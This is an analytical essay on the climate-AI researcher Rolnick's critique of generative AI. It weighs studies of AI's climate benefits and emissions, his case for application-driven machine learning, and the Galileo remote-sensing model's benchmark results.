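Rolnick rejects the argument, often made by technology companies, that AI's climate benefits will outweigh its energy use. "I'm so tired of this sales pitch," he wrote in a social media post quoted by Joshi, a clean-energy analyst and advocate. Rolnick argued that power-hungry systems such as ChatGPT are mostly not the ones that help the climate, so society can have the useful tools without them. Joshi tested this idea by classifying 154 claims of climate benefits from eight prominent documents. He found that 97% concerned "traditional" AI, such as forecasting and image recognition, and only four claims concerned consumer tools like ChatGPT. Only 26% of the claims cited a published academic paper, and 36% cited nothing.

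The result supports Rolnick's distinction, but the 97% is probably too high. Joshi counted unclear cases as traditional, along with chatbots built for a narrow purpose. Five of the eight documents came from Microsoft, its staff or Google. Joshi also gave every claim equal weight, regardless of how many tonnes of emissions it would save. Friends of the Earth's *Report Exposes Big Tech’s AI Climate Hoax* overstates the evidence by calling 74% of the claims "unproven". That is the share without an academic citation, and a claim can be true without one. Joshi examined promised benefits, so his count can't settle whether oil extraction or computing does more harm.

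*AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (Ye, Tol and Wang, 2026) adds an AI industry to DICE, a simplified model of the world economy and climate that economists use to weigh the cost of cutting emissions against the damage from warming. In one version AI raises growth modestly, as earlier information technology did, and in the other it sets off something like a new industrial revolution. Both versions assume that governments do little to cut emissions.

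| In 2100 | Standard DICE | Modest growth from AI | Industrial revolution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Growth in income per person | 1.8% a year | 2.1% a year | 4.1% a year |
| Emissions (billion tonnes a year) | 61.8 | 76.2 | 111.1 |
| Added by a larger economy | – | 12.8 | 21.2 |
| Added by computing | – | 9.9 | 40.4 |
| Extra warming | – | 0.1°C | 0.8°C |

Total emissions rise by less than AI adds because Ye and colleagues also assume that AI's helpful uses reduce emissions, by 3 billion tonnes in 2035. AI still makes warming worse in both versions. To cancel its own emissions, it would have to cut the carbon intensity of the whole economy by about 28% in the modest version and 90% in the other.

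In the modest version, the larger economy adds more emissions than computing does, which fits Rolnick's view that AI's wider effects matter most. In the industrial revolution version, computing adds almost twice as much as the larger economy. But the model can't test his ranking directly, because it treats the direct uses of AI only as a way to cut emissions and leaves out uses like AI-assisted oil drilling.

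It may also overstate emissions from computing. Ye and colleagues assumed that AI emitted 220 million tonnes a year in about 2020, a figure based on estimates for data centres in general. Joshi cites an estimate by the researcher Alex de Vries-Gao that AI emitted between 32.6 and 79.7 million tonnes in 2025, after years of rapid growth. The two figures may not cover exactly the same emissions, but such a high starting point probably inflates the results for computing in 2100. The results also depend heavily on climate policy. With little action, climate costs cancel a fifth to a quarter of AI's economic gains, but with the carbon tax that works best in the model, they cancel less than 4%.

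De Vries-Gao's estimate allows a rough test of the ranking. To do as much harm as all of AI's computing in 2025, AI would have to add 0.2 to 0.5 million barrels a day to the world's oil consumption. If only a quarter to a half of new oil adds to consumption, AI would have to raise production by about 0.4 to 2 million barrels a day, or 0.4% to 2% of the roughly 100 million the world uses. Donti cites a Greenpeace finding that AI has raised output by as much as 5% in some cases, so an average effect of 1% is believable, though a few successful projects are a poor guide to the whole industry.

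On this test, oil alone might have justified Rolnick's ranking in 2025. The IEA expects electricity use in AI-focused data centres to triple by 2030. If their emissions grow as fast, AI would have to raise oil production by 1.2% to 6% for oil alone to still justify the ranking. The ranking would then depend increasingly on advertising, driving and AI's effect on economic growth, for which the evidence is even weaker.

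## What does he think AI researchers should work on?

Rolnick wants more AI researchers to start from a real problem and design their methods around it. He made this case to machine learning specialists at a 2023 NeurIPS workshop, in a talk subtitled "A call for impact-guided innovation". In the abstract, he wrote that standard tests can leave out the limits and goals of the real task, and that a "one size fits all" method ignores useful information that a field already has. He added that work on specific problems can produce original algorithms, which matters to researchers whose careers depend on originality.

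Rolnick, Aspuru-Guzik and colleagues made the full argument a year later in *Application-Driven Innovation in Machine Learning* (2024). Its eleven authors include Donti and specialists in health, ecology and chemistry.

### Two kinds of research

Researchers doing methods-driven work aim for a generally better algorithm. They usually judge it on benchmarks, which are standard datasets with agreed ways of scoring. The best known is ImageNet, a huge collection of labelled photographs. Papers cited ImageNet and two other popular benchmarks 26,000 times in 2023.

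Application-driven research starts with something people need, such as a map of this season's crops. Researchers have to work out, usually with people who know the subject, what the software should predict, which errors matter and how to score them. Rolnick told Branswell that every project in his group has partners from the relevant field. Labelled examples are often scarce, so researchers make up for the shortage with other knowledge, such as where a photograph was taken or a physical law that the answer must obey. The power-grid network with built-in safety limits is an example.

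Rolnick and colleagues present the two kinds of research as complementary and want universities to teach both. They also argue that methods built for one problem are often useful elsewhere. For example, researchers developed Fourier neural operators to solve the equations of fluid flow, and others have since used them to increase the resolution of climate data and predict the properties of materials. The paper doesn't include a count of such cases, and a few successes can't show which kind of research produces more useful methods overall.

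The authors say little about who chooses the applications. This is a large omission given Rolnick's other concerns, because developing software that traces rock layers for an oil company is also application-driven research.

### Why a high score can fail in use

Labelling land from satellite images and identifying animals in photographs are both image classification, and a benchmark would score both on accuracy. But someone mapping a continent also needs software that runs efficiently, often on limited equipment. An ecologist may care more about how certain each identification is, because population estimates have to account for that uncertainty.

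The way researchers split their data can also inflate a score. Suppose someone cuts a satellite image of one farming district into 1,000 squares, trains a model on 800 chosen at random and tests it on the other 200. Nearly every test square has a neighbour in the training set with the same soil, weather and crops, so the model can do well by recognising the district but may fail in the next province. Testing on whole regions held back from training gives a better estimate of how the model will perform in new places.

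The paper's most striking example is less well supported. Rolnick and colleagues say that a random forest beats a vision transformer in many remote-sensing problems. A random forest is an older method that combines the votes of many decision trees, and a vision transformer is a modern network that cuts an image into patches and learns how they relate. The only citation for their claim is the paper that introduced the vision transformer, which isn't evidence for the comparison.

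Climate prediction provides better evidence. Sustainable Brands' *With AI, Less Is More When It Comes to Climate Prediction* reports that Björn Lütjens, Noelle Selin and others at MIT compared deep learning with linear pattern scaling, a simple method that assumes local climate changes in proportion to the global average temperature. If a town has warmed by 1.5°C for each degree of global warming, the method predicts 3°C of local warming when the world is 2°C hotter.

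On a common benchmark, a simple method called linear pattern scaling beat deep learning on nearly everything, including rainfall. But natural swings such as El Niño had skewed the scores in its favour. When the team used more data to allow for those swings, deep learning did slightly better on local rainfall, while the simple method still did better on temperature. The result supports Rolnick in two ways, since the simpler tool was better for temperature and the standard benchmark had ranked the methods wrongly on local rainfall. Linear pattern scaling can't predict extreme weather, though, so many users would still need something else.

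### Reviewers, employers and teachers

Rolnick and colleagues say their own profession's habits hold back application-driven work. Reviewers at the main conferences ask for results on familiar benchmarks even when those have little to do with the problem. Some dismiss a whole field, such as agriculture, as a niche. Others reject a method for being too simple, although simplicity may be what makes it usable. According to the paper, a common response is that somebody would have done it before if the method really worked so well. The software that assigns papers to reviewers also makes mistakes, because "forests" can mean trees or random forests.

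The authors want conferences to give each such paper at least some reviewers who know the application, and to count a new way of framing a task as an original contribution. They also want people submitting these papers to explain the field's jargon clearly and to compare their methods with classical ones as well as the latest.

Hiring committees tend to count publications. A researcher who spends a year collecting data and earning a community's trust will have fewer, and may publish them outside the usual conferences. The authors suggest that committees ask an expert from the other field for a reference, and that employers pay for data engineers to do some of the slow work.

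Students learn the same priorities early, through courses that present algorithms as a sequence in which each beats the last, and through competitions where they get a clean dataset and a question already chosen. Rolnick and colleagues want every machine learning degree to include some applied work, including practice in taking a project from the first conversation to a working tool. They also complain that the usual career question, "Academia or industry?", leaves out government jobs in weather, energy and transport.

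These claims rest on the authors' experience. They give no rejection rates or hiring figures, and they stand to benefit because they write the kind of paper they want conferences to accept. Their own publication record is mixed evidence. ICML, one of the main machine learning conferences, published this paper in 2024 and accepted two more from Rolnick's group in 2025, including one on finding abandoned oil wells. But a well-known group's acceptances are little evidence of how reviewers treat a new researcher.

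### Elephants and bees

Rolnick made this argument to climate specialists in his January 2026 keynote at the National Academies workshop. He compared large generative models, such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Midjourney, to elephants, and small models built for particular jobs to bees. In his slides, he described the large models as having a "top-down, problem-agnostic design" and some uses in climate work. He described the small ones as developed with users, able to run in many places, and needed in every sector.

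He then considered several answers to the question of which algorithms society needs, and labelled three of them the "wrong approach": "LLMs for everything", smaller LLMs for everything, and LLMs with "things" added. He recommended a mix of "some big generative AI" and "lots of small, focused AI". On a later slide, he added tools without AI, such as an ordinary search function or a better user interface. He also saw many uses for older methods, including random forests.

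By 2026 he was giving LLMs a limited place, a milder view than he had expressed two years earlier. In January 2024 he told Lowey that the growth in interest was in "the least productive kind of AI", which did not help the climate "in any clear way" and was as likely to harm it. He complained that the media paid far too much attention to systems like ChatGPT and too little to less flashy tools. His group saw few opportunities for LLMs to contribute much to climate action.

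Six of the attendees' written takeaways in the National Academies slides mention elephants or bees, mostly with approval. One attendee wrote that AI designed with experts in the field "can be as brilliant and busy as bees". Another wrote that one "cannot hide an elephant behind a bee".

The second comment is anonymous and could mean several things. If it means that the usefulness of small models doesn't justify the electricity that large ones use, Rolnick agrees, since he has rejected that argument himself. It could also be a criticism of Rolnick, because a talk about small models may leave an audience feeling better about AI while companies spend most of their money on large ones. His advice to researchers does little to change that spending, because researchers don't decide what the large companies build.

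### What he has said about AGI

Rolnick's criticism of generative AI is about existing products and the attention they receive. He has no known public statement on artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities, including whether researchers should try to build it or whether it could endanger humanity. He does not discuss AGI in the Lowey interview, the 2024 paper or the 2026 slides. His Bluesky posts between November 2024 and November 2025 are mostly about papers, jobs and events.

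The closest Rolnick comes to an answer is in the 2024 paper, where he and his colleagues wrote that some of the abilities people promise from machine learning are "merely techno-optimism and marketing", some already exist, and others may become possible. They did not say which abilities belong in which group.

Some technology leaders do connect the two subjects. The MaRS podcast *Infinity quest* plays a 2023 clip in which Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, says that addressing climate change would not be particularly difficult for a really powerful superintelligence. Rolnick has said that technology can't make society's decisions for it, but he was talking about the tools of the time, so his remark doesn't necessarily answer Altman's claim. Someone who thinks ChatGPT does little for the climate could still believe that AGI is near, far off or impossible.

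### Galileo, his main example

Rolnick's group and several partners built Galileo, a model for analysing satellite data. On his slide, Rolnick compared three sizes of model by number of parameters, the adjustable values inside a network. According to the slide, ChatGPT and DeepSeek, with about a trillion parameters, do not help with remote sensing. Standard vision transformers, with about 100 million, help "somewhat", and Galileo, with about one million, helps, with higher accuracy and much less labelled data.

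*Learning Global and Local Features in Pretrained Remote Sensing Models* (Tseng, Fuller and colleagues, 2025) describes how the model works. The researchers collected 127,155 examples from around the world, each covering a square 960 metres wide over 24 months. Every example combines optical and radar images from the European Sentinel satellites with other information, such as elevation, rainfall, temperature, night-time lights and population. A user doesn't need all of these. If clouds hide the ground, for instance, the model can work from radar alone.

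Galileo learns without human labels. The training program hides part of an example, and the network predicts a numerical description of the hidden patches from what it can still see. For hidden patch *j*, the error is, up to a constant factor,

−log [ exp(*s*ⱼⱼ / τ) ÷ Σₖ exp(*s*ⱼₖ / τ) ]

Here *s*ⱼₖ is the similarity between the prediction for patch *j* and the true description of patch *k*, the sum covers the hidden patches in the same example, and τ controls how sharply the formula separates close matches. With three patches and τ = 0.2, a prediction with a similarity of 0.9 to the right patch and 0.1 to each of the others has an error of 0.04. A prediction equally similar to all three has an error of 1.10, so the network has to learn what makes each patch different.

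Training alternates between two forms of this exercise. In the first, the program hides whole areas or periods and the network mostly predicts abstract descriptions of them, which teaches it large features such as glaciers. In the second, the program hides scattered patches and the network predicts something close to the raw pixels, which teaches it small features such as boats. In tests on a small version of the network, the first form alone scored 89.5% on classifying land use but only 58.9% on outlining marine debris. The second alone scored 86.9% and 71.5%. Combining them raised the land-use score to 91.0%, but the debris score was 67.8%, lower than with the second form alone.

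The team built its model in three sizes and compared them with 16 existing remote-sensing models. The table lists average ranks for some of them (lower is better). Vision transformers (ViTs) come in standard sizes, and Large is bigger than Base.

| Model | Size | Rank on images | Rank on changes over time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Galileo Base | ViT-Base | 3.0 | 1.8 |
| CROMA | ViT-Base | 4.3 | – |
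| Galileo Tiny | ViT-Tiny | 6.4 | 2.3 |
| SatMAE | ViT-Large | 10.4 | – |
| Galileo Nano | ViT-Nano | 10.9 | 3.5 |
| AnySat | ViT-Base | 11.1 | 4.5 |
| Prithvi 2.0 | ViT-Large | 11.7 | – |
| Presto | Own small design | – | 3.0 |

Rolnick's slide appears to combine the size of one version with the accuracy of another. A standard ViT-Base has about 86 million parameters, so the figure of one million probably describes Nano. Nano beats some much larger models but ranks well behind the best models on images. The version with the best results is about as large as the "standard vision transformers" that Rolnick said help only somewhat.

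The claim about labelled data holds for some tasks. When the team trained on 1% of the labels for a land-use test, Galileo Base scored 63.5% and its best rival scored 56.9%. But on marine debris, also with 1% of the labels, it scored 14.7% and CROMA scored 24.4%. Tseng and colleagues didn't test ChatGPT or any other LLM, so their results can't support the "no" in the slide's top row.

Galileo is also less specialized than the slide's comparison to a bee suggests. When Rolnick announced its acceptance at ICML, he called it a "foundation model", meaning a general model that people adapt to many tasks. In the 2024 paper, he and his co-authors listed the rise of such models as a feature of methods-driven research. Galileo covers only remote sensing, and its inputs were chosen to suit that field's needs, but it is designed for many tasks within the field.

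### Will general models win anyway?

In chess, speech recognition and translation, general learning methods with more data and computing power overtook systems built on expert knowledge. If the same happens in climate work, researchers who build specialised tools may be wasting their time.

Dan Hammer, who co-founded a start-up that sells infrastructure for satellite data, made a related argument the day after Rolnick's keynote. In the National Academies transcript, Hammer says it is "much better to train one large model than 10 smaller models" until there is evidence to the contrary. He showed a system that finds solar farms in Texas from a typed request. He estimated that building a separate detector for solar panels would once have taken about a week.

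Galileo's results partly support Hammer. All three versions used the same data and training method, and the bigger ones ranked higher on average. But a better choice of data and training can outweigh size. Galileo Tiny beat several ViT-Large models, including Prithvi 2.0, a NASA model that Hammer called one of the best available. The ranking comes from Galileo's own developers, though they reran every rival model and tuned its settings.

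Hammer and Rolnick also disagree less than their slogans imply. Hammer's large models learn from satellite images, so they are not LLMs. He wants to judge them on tasks that matter to the public, such as finding waste dumps near rivers, which is close to what Rolnick means by starting from users' needs.

More data won't settle every case, because nobody has observations from a much hotter world. RealClimate (2026) calls this lack of data perhaps the biggest problem with using machine learning to produce local climate projections, and argues that machine learning should complement traditional methods, which have different weaknesses. The climate scientist Karen McKinnon raised the same worry at the workshop, although she was enthusiastic about AI climate models that run on a laptop. She was amused that a million parameters now counts as small, since that is a lot to someone who still uses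 linear regression. A model of that size can be just as hard to inspect as a bigger one.

AI agents are a harder problem for Rolnick's position. They are LLMs with added tools, which he calls the wrong approach in his slides, and they now write software and do a growing share of AI research. An ecologist who can't program could ask an agent to choose a method, train a small model and test it. Large general models would then be building the specialised tools, which would no longer depend on specialised AI researchers.

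The finished tool would still often be small, to keep down the cost of running it. Covering the world's land once, in squares the size of Galileo's, takes about 160 million runs. At a hundredth of a second per run, one machine would finish in 19 days. At one second per run, it would need five years. It therefore makes sense to use a large model once to build the tool, but very little sense to run one on every square.

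So Rolnick is probably right about what should run in the field, and too dismissive of using LLMs to build it. Agents also change which parts of his advice matter most. They can most easily take over designing and tuning a network. Someone still has to collect labels in places with no data, find out which mistakes a farmer or grid operator can't tolerate, and check the tool where people will use it. Rolnick and colleagues described these tasks as much of the work in 2024, and reviewers and hiring committees reward them least.
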